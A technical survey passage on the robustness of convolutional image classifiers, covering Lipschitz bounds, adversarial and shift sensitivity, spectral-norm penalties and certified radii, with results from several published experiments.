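Suppose a perturbation of norm 0.1 changes a network's score by 2. Then the network's Lipschitz constant is at least 20, and so is the product of its spectral norms. If the network belongs to the RKHS that Bietti and Mairal constructed, its RKHS norm is also at least 20.

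A changed label is informative even if nobody records the scores. Let $f$ be the score of the predicted class minus the score of the class that replaces it. Before the change, $f$ equals the image's margin over the second class, and afterwards it is zero or negative. If the image moved by a distance $r$, then

$$\frac{\|f\|}{\text{margin}}\ge\frac1r.$$

If a label flips at a distance of 0.25, the norm of $f$ is therefore at least four times the margin. Comparing the norm with the margin avoids the problem of scale that makes growing norms under cross-entropy hard to interpret.

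A failed search for a perturbation does not prove that a network is stable. In the four-pixel network with $a=10$, a search that changes only the two bright pixels of the striped image, by a total length of 0.1, lowers the score by at most 0.07. A change of the same length to the dark pixels can lower it by 0.71. Khromov and Singh note that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, so any practical search can miss the worst direction.

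Random noise is an especially weak way to search for perturbations that change a network's score. If the score is roughly linear near an image with $d$ pixel values, noise of a given length typically changes it by only $1/\sqrt d$ of the largest change possible at that length. For a colour image of 224×224 pixels, $\sqrt d$ is about 388.

### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". One of its networks was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and misclassified 1.6% of MNIST's test digits. Adversarial changes with a root mean square of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training set to zero. Gaussian noise five times as strong produced an error rate of only 5%.

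The perturbations also caused errors in a network trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of this size on separate halves of the MNIST training set, then enlarged the perturbations made for the first network to 0.1 per pixel. The second network misclassified 43% of the resulting images, compared with 2.7% under noise of the same strength. However, these networks are poor evidence about SGD, because Szegedy and colleagues trained them with L-BFGS rather than SGD and added weight decay.

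Szegedy and colleagues also tested AlexNet. Changing 64 images by an average of 0.0065 per pixel made the network label all of them ostriches. The spectral norms of its eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, not counting the layers that normalise contrast. With a product that large, even a margin of 10 guarantees a stable label only for perturbations shorter than about 0.00001. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a large product does not by itself prove instability.

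Later CNNs are also sensitive to small image changes without special training, even before the final classifier. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, altered an image until the network's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to an image of another class. In their examples from VGG-16 and DenseNet-161, two deep CNNs with ordinary training on ImageNet, the altered image still looked almost exactly like the original. With networks trained on adversarial examples, the altered image contained recognisable parts of the other image. The learned representation can therefore change a lot when the image barely changes, which the fixed representation $\Phi$ cannot do.

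Training on adversarial examples improves stability but usually lowers accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 186 networks trained this way. Twenty of them, tested on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of length 0.5, averaged 92% accuracy on unchanged images and 76% under attack. On unchanged images, they were 3.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. The average gap was 17.5 points in the CIFAR-100 tests, which limited the change to each pixel instead of the total length of the perturbation. Bunzel did not attack the ordinary networks, so these figures show how much accuracy is lost by training for stability, but not how stable ordinary training makes a network.

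### One-pixel shifts

A one-pixel shift can produce an image far from the original in Euclidean distance, so a changed prediction may give only a weak lower bound on the network's norm. The change in prediction can also have a cause that no norm captures.

Suppose the four-pixel network with $a=1$ computed its filter only at positions 1 and 3. This is called subsampling, and it saves computation. The network would still score both training images correctly, but it would give the striped image a score of 1 and the same image shifted by one pixel a score of 0. The original network gives both a score of 1. Subsampling also lowers the product of spectral norms from 2 to 1, so the network with the smaller norm is less stable under this shift.

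In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) measured how often one-pixel shifts change the predictions of practical CNNs. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and networks trained by others. In one test, they shifted a random crop of each image. In another, they shrank the image to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The table shows how often the predicted label changed for networks from two software packages.

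| Network | Package | Shifted crop | Small image on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG-16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

These rates are for a fixed change, because Azulay and Weiss did not search for the most damaging shift. They also recorded how much the probability of the top class changed, which averaged 0.086 for the PyTorch ResNet-50 in the black-background test. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, has a Lipschitz constant of ½. The scores must therefore have changed by at least 0.17 on average, and possibly much more where the network was confident.

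The experiment measured networks only after training. Azulay and Weiss compared sensitivity with how typical an image was, but not with test error. For images that closely resembled some training images, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted label. For the least typical images, it did so nearly 30% of the time, even with ordinary crops.

They trace much of the problem to subsampling. If a network doesn't subsample, averaging over all positions at the end removes the effect of any shift, but subsampling limits this to shifts that are multiples of the total subsampling factor. In InceptionResNetV2 this factor is 60, so only one shift in 3,600 is sure to leave the averages unchanged.

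Blurring a layer's output before subsampling helps, but a later ReLU can undo the benefit. In an example adapted from theirs, one pixel in a row of seven is bright. After a blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, keeping every second value leaves $(0,4,4,0)$ for one position of the bright pixel and $(1,6,1,0)$ for the position next to it. Both add up to 8, but if the next layer subtracts 5 from each value and applies a ReLU, the totals become 0 and 1.

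In their tests of networks with such blurring, a one-pixel shift still changed the predicted label about 15% of the time for small images on a black background. A CNN with no subsampling was exactly invariant to shifts on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of the same design with subsampling. The invariance came entirely from the architecture and did not depend on limiting any norm.

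Larger models and training sets have not removed the problem. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) simulated a slight turn of the camera, which moves the image by one pixel and brings new content in at the edge. The shift significantly changed the representation of about 40% of test images in leading models, including one trained on two billion captioned images. It also fooled networks designed to be invariant to cyclic shifts 11% of the time, because in a cyclic shift the pixels that leave one edge return at the other instead of being replaced by new content.

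### Deformations before and after training

Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, tested networks on smoothly deformed images before and after training. They trained variants of VGG on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Some had pooling layers, and others lowered the resolution in other ways. To deform an ImageNet image, they moved 25 control points by up to 10 pixels in each direction and interpolated smoothly between them.

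Their measure is the cosine distance between a layer's outputs for the original and the deformed image, divided by the median distance for two different images. A value of 0 means the deformation does not change the direction of the layer's output, and 1 means it changes the direction as much as replacing the image with a different one typically does.

Ruderman and colleagues found that, before training, networks with pooling were less sensitive to deformations than networks without it. Training made the networks with pooling more sensitive and the others less sensitive, until both had almost the same pattern across layers. They plotted sensitivity for every layer but did not relate it to test error. Training seems to move networks towards a level of sensitivity that suits the task, whether they start above or below it, rather than simply lowering sensitivity.

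The networks without pooling became stable mainly by learning smoother filters. Ruderman and colleagues measured a filter's roughness as the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring weights, divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. It is 0 for a constant filter and about 1.87 for the random initial filters. Training lowered roughness in every architecture on both data sets. Blurring the random filters before training also made the networks more stable to deformations, which suggests that smoothness is a cause of stability.

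A smooth filter can have a large spectral norm. A 3×3 filter whose nine weights are all ⅓ has length 1 and roughness 0, but it triples the brightness of a uniform image, so its spectral norm is 3, the highest possible for a 3×3 filter of length 1. A filter with a single weight of 1 in the middle has the same length, a roughness of 4 and a spectral norm of 1. The product of spectral norms therefore cannot be used to detect the change that made these networks more stable.

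### Deformations compared with noise

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, compared the effects of deformations and noise. A diffeomorphism is a smooth, reversible deformation. They drew random ones that moved pixels by about one pixel on average, and for each image they also added random noise that changed it by the same Euclidean length. Write $\tau x$ for the deformed image, $x+\eta$ for the noisy one and $z$ for a different test image. Their measures are

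$$D=\frac{\operatorname{med}\|f(\tau x)-f(x)\|^2}{\operatorname{med}\|f(x)-f(z)\|^2},\qquad G=\frac{\operatorname{med}\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2}{\operatorname{med}\|f(x)-f(z)\|^2},\qquad R=\frac DG,$$

where med is the median over images and random changes. If $R=0.01$, a deformation typically moves the output a tenth as far as noise of the same length.

Before training, $R$ was about 1 for every architecture tested. After training, it usually fell to between 0.01 and 0.1 for modern networks, such as ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, on four image data sets. Simple networks did not improve this way. For LeNet, an early CNN with two convolutional layers, $R$ fell only to about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other data sets. For a fully connected network, $R$ rose during training.

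The value of $R$ can fall without the network reacting less to deformations. If $D$ stays the same and $G$ grows a hundredfold, $R$ falls from 1 to 0.01. Petrini and colleagues found that $G$ always increased with the number of training images, while $D$ rose in some cases and fell in others.

Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was roughly $0.2\sqrt R$, so an $R$ of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 2%. The table shows the correlation between the logarithm of the test error and the logarithm of each measure.

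| Data set | Deformations, $D$ | Noise, $G$ | Relative, $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| SVHN (photographed digits) | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

The figure of 0.97 is the most favourable one. On MNIST and Tiny ImageNet, $R$ predicts the error only slightly better than $D$ does, and on SVHN it does worse. The negative correlations in the middle column are more consistent, since the more accurate networks were more sensitive to noise on all five data sets.

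Petrini and colleagues suggest that an accurate network needs steep slopes near the boundary between classes. Suppose the label depends only on the sign of an image's first coordinate, and the training set contains $(0.1,5)$ with label $+1$ and $(-0.1,-5)$ with label $-1$. A linear classifier that uses only the first coordinate needs a slope of 10 to fit the labels. The shortest weight vector that fits them has length 0.2, but it relies almost entirely on the second coordinate and will misclassify many new images. Adding images in which the second coordinate varies independently of the label would make the classifier steeper and more accurate. In this example, a preference for small norms makes it harder to learn which changes to an image don't affect its label.

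### Typical and worst-case changes

Training can thus make a network much less sensitive to typical deformations than to noise, even though tiny adversarial perturbations still change its predictions. Suppose noise of length 1 changes a roughly linear score by 0.1, and $R=0.01$. A typical deformation of that length then changes the score by 0.01, but the worst perturbation of that length changes it by $0.1\sqrt d$, which is about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image, where $\sqrt d$ is about 55.

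The evidence for this contrast comes from separate experiments. Petrini and colleagues measured the effects of deformations and noise, and Szegedy and colleagues searched for adversarial perturbations, but neither group tested both deformations and adversarial perturbations. Both groups used AlexNet, but Petrini's version was trained on CIFAR-10 and Szegedy's on ImageNet. The contrast is plausible for ordinary CNNs, but we can't determine from these data whether the networks that improve most on deformations are more or less sensitive to adversarial changes.

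The tests also do not confirm stability to every small deformation. Ruderman et al. and Petrini et al. averaged over random deformations, whereas Bietti and Mairal's deformation bound covers the worst one. Ruderman et al. cite earlier studies in which geometric transformations chosen to mislead CNNs often did so.

### Data augmentation, architecture and task

The stability that these networks learn may come from a source other than SGD, such as data augmentation, which shows the network randomly altered copies of each training image. To test this, Petrini and colleagues trained ResNet-18 without augmentation, with random shifts, and with random smooth deformations. The choice had only a small effect on $R$, so augmentation is not the main cause. Azulay and Weiss found that augmentation had a larger effect on stability to shifts, but mainly for the kinds of altered images that the networks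 had seen in training.

Architecture matters more. Petrini and colleagues trained LeNet and ResNet-18 on the same CIFAR-10 images with SGD, but $R$ ended near 0.6 for LeNet and below 0.1 for ResNet-18. The fully connected network is a less clean comparison because they trained it with Adam.

The task also has a large influence. Ruderman and colleagues created artificial classes by deforming single MNIST digits, and networks learned smoother filters when the deformations within each class were stronger. They also trained networks with different downsampling methods on CIFAR-10. These networks converged to a common pattern of sensitivity when trained with the true labels, but ended with different patterns when trained with random labels. The images and the training procedure were the same, so the convergence must depend on the link between images and labels.

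None of these experiments isolates the effect of SGD. Petrini and colleagues used weight decay for every CNN and stopped at the epoch with the best validation accuracy, so they did not train their networks on the data loss alone. Attributing the learned stability to SGD would require training without weight decay and changing only the optimiser between runs.

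## Experiments with explicit norm penalties

Researchers can also add a penalty on the network's norm to the training objective and see what changes. If SGD alone kept the norm as small as is useful, the penalty should make little difference.

### What a penalty guarantees

Suppose the objective is the mean logistic loss plus a penalty on the squared spectral norms of the $L$ layers:

$$J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log(1+e^{-q_i})+\lambda\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|^2,$$

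where $q_i$ is the margin of image $i$. If all the weights are zero, every score is zero, so the loss is $\ln2\approx0.693$ and the penalty is zero. The loss can never be negative. Any network whose objective is no higher than that of the zero network therefore satisfies

$$\lambda\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|^2\le\ln2.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, the sum of the squared norms is at most 69.3. For 11 layers, the AM-GM inequality then limits the product of the norms to $(69.3/11)^{5.5}$, or about 25,000.

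This argument requires no theorem about SGD because it holds however the optimiser reached the network. Evaluating $J$ once at the end of training is enough to check the condition. Training on the data loss alone corresponds to $\lambda=0$, for which the inequality gives no limit.

A limit of 25,000 is loose. For an image with a margin of 10, it guarantees only that perturbations shorter than 0.0004 leave the label unchanged. With ten classes, the zero network's loss is $\ln10$ instead of $\ln2$, and the limit on the product rises to about 18 million. The limit falls as training lowers the objective. At $J=0.3$, the two-class network has a sum of at most 30 and a product of at most about 250.

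Increasing $\lambda$ also lowers the limit, but not indefinitely. To guarantee a product of 1 in advance, $\lambda$ must be about 0.063. At that value, the zero network minimizes the objective if the images have length 1 and the network has no biases.

Weight decay gives a similar guarantee, because the sum of squared weights also bounds the product, but the limit is far looser. Software usually defines the penalty as $\lambda/2$ times that sum. With a typical $\lambda$ of 0.0001 and two classes, the squared weights can add up to about 13,900. For 11 layers of 3×3 filters, this limits the product only to about $2\times10^{22}$, which easily allows the growth that Khromov and Singh measured in a ResNet-50 trained with the same amount of weight decay.

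### Penalising and limiting the layer norms

SGD needs the gradient of the penalty as well as its value. For a squared spectral norm, the gradient is $2\|W\|\,uv^\top$, where $v$ is the input direction that the layer stretches most and $u$ is the direction of the resulting output. An exact calculation takes a singular value decomposition of $W$. Yoshida and Miyato proposed a cheaper method in 2017, based on power iteration:

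1. Start with a random vector $v$ of length 1.
2. Compute $Wv$ and rescale it to length 1 to get $u$.
3. Compute $W^\top u$ and rescale it to length 1 to get a new $v$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then use $\|Wv\|$ as the estimate of the norm.

If a layer's matrix has 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $v$ starts with equal components in both directions, the estimate rises from 1.58 to 1.96 after one round and 1.997 after two, approaching the true norm of 2 from below. Bietti and colleagues used one or two rounds per training step. This can be enough because the weights change slowly and each step can start from the previous step's $v$.

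The penalty reduces only the largest stretch. In the same layer, with $\lambda=0.1$, one step of size 0.1 lowers the stretch of 2 to 1.96 and leaves the stretch of 1 unchanged. A penalty on the squared weights with the same $\lambda$ would also lower the stretch of 1 to 0.98. This difference grows with the size of the layer. If a layer passes on 100 numbers unchanged, its squared weights add up to 100, and training can reduce that sum to 1 by discarding 99 of the numbers. The layer then loses most of its information, but its spectral norm is still 1.

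A projection sets a limit $\tau$ on each layer's norm instead. After every SGD step, the program computes the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix, replaces every singular value above $\tau$ with $\tau$, and rebuilds the matrix. Bietti and colleagues found that the loss hardly fell when they imposed the final limit from the beginning. They therefore tightened it gradually:

$$\tau_t=\tau\,(1+e^{-t/\kappa}).$$

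The constant $\kappa$ was 2 epochs in the accuracy experiments and 50 in the robustness experiments. With $\tau=0.8$ and $\kappa=50$, the limit is 1.6 at the start, 1.09 after 50 epochs and 0.84 after 150.

### Penalising measured sensitivity

In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues distinguish methods that regularise the weights, such as spectral penalties, from those that regularise gradients, activations or the margins between classes. Bietti and colleagues tested two penalties that act on the network's response to its input.

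The gradient penalty, $\|\nabla f\|^2$, uses the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. For each batch, the program finds the image with the longest gradient and adds that gradient's squared length to the objective. Because the penalty contains a gradient, the program must differentiate twice to compute the SGD step. The adversarial penalty, $\|f\|_\delta^2$, uses the largest change in score that a perturbation of limited length can cause. The program searches for that perturbation with five steps of gradient ascent on the pixels. With several classes, it calculates either penalty for each class and adds the results. Neither penalty uses the labels, so both can use unlabelled images.

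For each training image, adversarial training searches for the small change that raises the loss most, and SGD then trains on the changed images. The most common search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several gradient steps and moves back within the allowed distance whenever it goes too far. Adversarial training puts less pressure on images that already have large margins, because the logistic loss is flatter there. Lowering the score by 1 raises the loss by 0.62 when the margin is 0, but by only 0.011 when the margin is 5. A separate penalty on the score would put the same pressure on both images. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the weaker pressure may help when the classes are easy to separate, but they warn that the norm may become large away from the training images.

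They also tested a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which takes less computation than adversarial training and has nearly the same effect when the perturbations are small. In another experiment, they applied 32 random deformations to each digit in a batch and penalised the largest squared change in the score.

All these sensitivity penalties act on lower bounds of the RKHS norm, so they can't guarantee that the norm is small. Spectral penalties and limits act on the upper bound, so combining them with sensitivity penalties acts on both bounds.

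### The spectral norm of a convolution

The upper bound is valid only if the program computes the right norm, and it is easy to compute the wrong one for a convolutional layer. A layer that slides the filter $(1,1,1)$ around a ring of pixels triples the brightness of a uniform image, so its spectral norm is 3. A common shortcut reshapes the layer's filters into a matrix with one row per output channel and takes that matrix's spectral norm. For this layer, the shortcut gives the filter's length as a vector, $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, instead of 3.

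*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) proves that the shortcut never overestimates the layer's spectral norm. The reshaped matrix is a block of the full matrix that maps the layer's input to its output, and a block cannot have a larger spectral norm than the whole matrix. *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization* (2024) describes the shortcut as an upper bound, but the filter $(1,1,1)$ is a counterexample.

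Mistaking the shortcut norm for the true norm would invalidate the penalty's guarantee. If eight of the 11 layers have 3×3 filters and the penalty uses the shortcut for them, each of those layers can have a true norm up to three times its penalised norm. The product of the true norms can then be $3^8=6{,}561$ times the product of the penalised norms, which raises the limit from 25,000 to about 160 million.

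*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) showed how to compute a convolutional layer's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value, exactly for an image that wraps around at the edges. With one input and one output channel, the filter multiplies each wave in the image by a Fourier coefficient, and the absolute values of these coefficients are the layer's singular values. For the filter $(1,1,1)$ on a ring of four pixels, they are 3, 1, 1 and 1. With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix of coefficients, one for every pair of input and output channels, and the layer's singular values are those of all these matrices together.

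For a 32×32 image with 64 channels, the full matrix has 65,536 rows and columns, so computing its singular value decomposition is impractical. The Fourier method needs 1,024 decompositions of 64×64 matrices. The shortcut produces only 64 singular values, while the actual layer has 65,536. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025), a paper on computing these singular values, makes the same objection to the shortcut.

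Most CNNs surround the image with zeros rather than wrapping it around. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) notes that the Fourier method is then not exact. According to *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026), the norm approaches the Fourier value as the image becomes much larger than the filter, so the difference is small for large images. For the filter $(1,1,1)$ with zeros at the edges, the norm is 2.62 on a row of four pixels and 2.99 on a row of 32.

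Sedghi and colleagues also used their method to limit the norm during training. The program caps the singular values at every frequency and transforms the result back into a filter. That filter may be as wide as the image, so the program sets all weights outside the original filter size to zero, which can push the norm above the limit again. For example, capping $(1,1,1)$ at 1 on the ring of four pixels gives $(½,½,½)$ with a fourth weight of $-½$. Removing the fourth weight leaves a norm of 1.5, and a second round lowers it to 1.125. Sedghi and colleagues found that a single round often came close to the limit, and the next round, some training steps later, could correct the rest.

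Sedghi and colleagues tested the method on a 32-layer residual network with batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10. Without a cap, the norms of its convolutional layers were between 2.5 and 2.8 and its test error was 6.2%. Capping the norms every 100 steps at 1.0 lowered the error to 5.5%, and capping them at 0.5 lowered it to 5.3%, but a cap of 0.1 raised it to 6.7%. Capping the reshaped matrix instead gave the same best accuracy. This shortcut therefore seems adequate for improving accuracy, at least on this data set, even though it can't support a guarantee.

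The Fourier method becomes expensive for large images. Grishina and colleagues' alternative has a cost that doesn't depend on the image size. They write the filters of a layer as an array $K$ with four indices, for the output channel, the input channel, the row and the column. Multiplying $K$ by one vector of length 1 for each index and adding everything up gives a single number, and the largest possible size of that number is the tensor norm $\|K\|_\sigma$. For filters of $h$ by $w$ pixels, they prove that the layer's true norm $\|T\|$ satisfies

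$$\|K\|_\sigma\le\|T\|\le\sqrt{hw}\,\|K\|_\sigma.$$

The upper bound follows from the Fourier view. A wave multiplies the filter's rows and columns by complex numbers of size 1, which form vectors of length $\sqrt h$ and $\sqrt w$. Scaling these vectors to length 1 gives a factor of $\sqrt{hw}$, and what remains is at most the tensor norm, which is the maximum over all vectors of length 1. For $(1,1,1)$, the tensor norm is $\sqrt3$ and the bound is $\sqrt3\times\sqrt3=3$, which is exact. A version of power iteration estimates the tensor norm by improving one of the four vectors at a time. The vectors must be complex, because the maximum over real vectors can be too small to give a valid bound.

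Grishina and colleagues tested the bound on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The exact norms of its convolutional layers ranged from 1.2 to 16.3, and the bound was at most 25% too high in all but the first two layers. During training on CIFAR-100, a penalty based on the bound increased the time per epoch from 141.0 to 143.6 seconds, whereas the Fourier method ran out of memory.

The spectral penalty also improved accuracy on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-18 reached 73.1% with neither penalty, 73.8% with weight decay, 74.0% with the spectral penalty and 75.0% with both. Weight decay and the spectral penalty therefore don't simply duplicate each other. Adding the spectral penalty to a larger network, ResNet-34 on ImageNet, improved accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points.

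### Accuracy with few training examples

Bietti and colleagues made a broader comparison on tasks with little training data, where regularisation matters most. Their main experiment used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to train VGG-11 and ResNet-18, which reach 91% and 93% accuracy with the full training set. They trained for 500 epochs using SGD with momentum, without batch normalisation so it wouldn't interfere with the spectral norms. They chose the strength of each penalty, the learning rate and the best epoch on 10,000 separate labelled images. The table shows test accuracy in percent, with and without data augmentation by random flips and crops.

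| Method | VGG-11, augmented | VGG-11, not augmented | ResNet-18, augmented | ResNet-18, not augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50.7 | 43.8 | 45.2 | 37.1 |
| Weight decay | 51.3 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Spectral penalty (power iteration) | 54.6 | 45.1 | 47.0 | 39.6 |
| Spectral projection | 54.1 | 46.7 | 47.1 | 37.3 |
| Adversarial training | 51.3 | 44.4 | 45.8 | 41.9 |
| Adversarial penalty | 51.4 | 45.1 | 48.7 | 43.7 |
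| Gradient penalty | 54.8 | 46.4 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| Gradient penalty and spectral projection | 55.2 | 46.8 | 49.1 | 44.9 |

Weight decay changed accuracy by less than a point in every column, while the gradient penalty added between 2.6 and 7.9 points. All these networks were trained with SGD, so the first row shows how well its implicit regularisation worked with no help except the choice of the best epoch. It left considerable room for improvement in these experiments. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the norms, so this is only indirect evidence that SGD had left them too large.

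To check that the differences weren't due to chance, Bietti and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on ten new random subsets, using 1,000 and 5,000 images. The gradient penalty was significantly better than weight decay in all eight combinations of network, data size and augmentation. Spectral projection was better in all but the two combinations that used ResNet-18 with 1,000 images.

The evidence for combining methods is weaker. Adding spectral projection to one of the two gradient penalties (on the score or on the loss) gave a significant gain in only six of 16 comparisons, although Bietti and colleagues conclude that combinations tend to outperform the individual methods. With 5,000 augmented images, ResNet-18 reached 72.7% without any penalty, 77.7% with projection and the loss-gradient penalty, and only 72.2% with projection and the score-gradient penalty. Poor tuning may be part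 of the reason, because Bietti and colleagues tried just three strengths of the score-gradient penalty in the combination, compared with seven when they used it alone.

In a second experiment, Bietti and colleagues tested the link to deformations. They trained a five-layer CNN on 300 or 1,000 MNIST digits and took small deformations of those digits from the Infinite MNIST data set. The network used 3×3 filters followed by average pooling, to match the assumptions of the deformation theorem more closely. The table again shows test accuracy in percent.

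| Method | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 89.3 | 94.1 |
| Spectral projection | 90.7 | 95.0 |
| Weight decay, training on deformed digits too | 92.4 | 95.6 |
| Adversarial penalty | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| Deformation penalty | 94.4 | 97.1 |
| Adversarial and deformation penalties | 95.2 | 97.7 |

Penalising the response to deformations worked better than adding deformed digits to the training set. With 300 digits, it reduced the error from 7.6% to 5.6%. The adversarial penalty did almost as well without deformations. The two penalties together were significantly better than either alone across ten random subsets. Bietti and colleagues attribute this to a tighter lower bound on the RKHS norm, since each penalty detects changes in the score that the other may miss. The experiment measured accuracy on ordinary test digits and didn't directly test stability to deformations.

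The largest relative gains were in protein classification, where the task is to decide from a protein's amino acid sequence whether it belongs to a given family. Bietti and colleagues trained a CNN with three convolutional layers on 102 such tasks, with 100 training sequences each. They chose the penalty strengths on 51 tasks and tested them on the other 51. Their score, auROC50, measures how well the network ranks members of the family above other proteins. It averaged 0.42 without a penalty, 0.43 with weight decay, 0.58 with either spectral projection or the adversarial penalty, and 0.63 with both.

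This result is weaker evidence about SGD, because Bietti and colleagues trained these networks with Adam. Some test sequences may also have appeared in the tasks used for tuning, possibly with different labels. Random changes to the training sequences narrowed the differences, raising the score without a penalty to 0.54 and the score for the best combination to 0.64.

### Robustness to adversarial attacks

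Bietti and colleagues tested resistance to perturbations separately, because a network can be more accurate on unchanged images without being resistant. They trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with augmentation for 300 epochs, varying the strength of each penalty. They then attacked the finished networks with a 40-step PGD search and compared accuracy with and without the attack.

Spectral penalties and projections did not produce robust networks on their own, although they had improved accuracy on small data sets. Adversarial training worked best when accuracy on unchanged images had to stay high, and the adversarial penalty was useful against larger perturbations. Adding spectral projection to adversarial training improved robustness further. Stricter limits tended to lower accuracy on unchanged images but could help against the strongest attacks.

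The spectral methods may have failed on their own partly because they limited the wrong norm. Bietti and colleagues say in their appendix that they used the reshaped filters. With 3×3 filters, a limit of 0.8 on the reshaped matrix allows a true norm of up to 2.4, so the product of the norms across eight such layers can reach about 1,100. Cross-entropy also rewards larger scores, so training can lower the loss by using whatever sensitivity the limit allows. The result therefore doesn't show that strict limits on the true norms would fail, and certified networks rely on such limits.

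In the experiment, adversarial training also moved the two bounds in opposite directions. Bietti and colleagues measured the lower bound as the largest change in score that a small perturbation caused on 1,000 training images, and compared it with the product of spectral norms. As they strengthened adversarial training, the lower bound fell but the product rose. Differences in the scale of the scores can't explain this, because multiplying the scores by a constant would change both quantities by the same factor.

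An example with a one-dimensional input shows how this can happen. Suppose the training inputs are 0 and 1, with target scores of $-1$ and $+1$. A straight line through both points has a slope of 2. A network can resist every perturbation of up to 0.4 by keeping its score constant from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1. The score must then rise by 2 between 0.4 and 0.6, which takes a slope of 10. The slope at the training inputs has fallen from 2 to 0, but the Lipschitz constant has risen from 2 to 10.

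Bietti and colleagues give a similar explanation. Separating whole neighbourhoods of the training images may require a more complex function than separating the images themselves, so the network may have a large RKHS norm and be stable only near the training data. This remains a conjecture, because the product is only an upper bound. On CIFAR-10, local stability was enough to protect many test images too.

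The upper and lower bounds stayed closer together with the gradient and adversarial penalties. For the gradient penalty, Bietti and colleagues also divided the margins of the training images by the lower bound. By this measure, weaker penalties gave better results for small perturbations and stronger penalties for large ones, and attacks on test images showed the same pattern. Their theorem on adversarial error requires the true norm, not the lower bound, so this agreement supports the theory but does not certify that any of the networks are robust.

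### Tuning and computing costs

Training with a penalty takes more runs because its strength has to be chosen. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Bietti and colleagues did four runs without a penalty, one for each learning rate they tried. They did 28 runs each for weight decay and the gradient penalty, and 48 for adversarial training with spectral projection. To choose between the runs in the smaller experiment, they used ten times as many labelled images for validation as for training. In practice, anyone with that many labelled images would probably train on them. When they used only 1,000 images for validation, most accuracies changed by less than two points and the gradient penalties kept their advantage over weight decay.

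A badly chosen penalty strength can also make training unreliable. On MNIST, the loss-gradient penalty with deformed training digits reached 95.1% accuracy in the original experiment with 300 digits, but it did poorly on some of the new random subsets because training became unstable. Sedghi and colleagues, by contrast, found that limiting the spectral norms of their residual network made the result less dependent on the other settings and improved the best result. They trained the network with 150 combinations of limit, learning rate, batch size and decay schedule.

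The penalties differ in how much computation they add. A spectral penalty adds a few matrix multiplications per layer, and this extra work needn't depend on the number of images in the batch. An adversarial penalty with five search steps needs five extra forward and backward passes through the network for every batch, so training takes several times as long.

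## Methods that hold the norm below a fixed limit

A fixed limit prevents a large norm whatever the data and whichever path SGD takes, while a penalty only discourages one. Researchers have built such limits into the representation, the layers and the optimiser.

### From a score gap to a certified radius

Let $F(x)$ be the vector of scores that a network gives an image, with one score per class, and suppose the Lipschitz constant of $F$ is at most $L$. Let $y$ be the class with the highest score and $j$ any other class. The gap $F_y-F_j$ is the inner product of $F(x)$ with a vector that has 1 in position $y$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$. A perturbation of length $r$ moves $F$ by at most $Lr$, so by Cauchy–Schwarz it reduces the gap by at most $\sqrt2\,Lr$. The label therefore stays the same under every perturbation shorter than

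$$r=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

which is the certified radius. With a gap of 1 and $L=1$, the radius is about 0.71. The worst case is a perturbation that lowers the top score by ½ and raises the runner-up by ½, which moves the score vector by $\sqrt{½^2+½^2}\approx0.71$.

A large gap does not ensure a stable prediction unless $L$ is small. In an example from *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), an ordinary ResNet-56 classified a CIFAR-10 image with a gap of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 closed it. A network with $L=1$ had a certified radius of 0.24 around the same image, which requires a gap of only 0.34.

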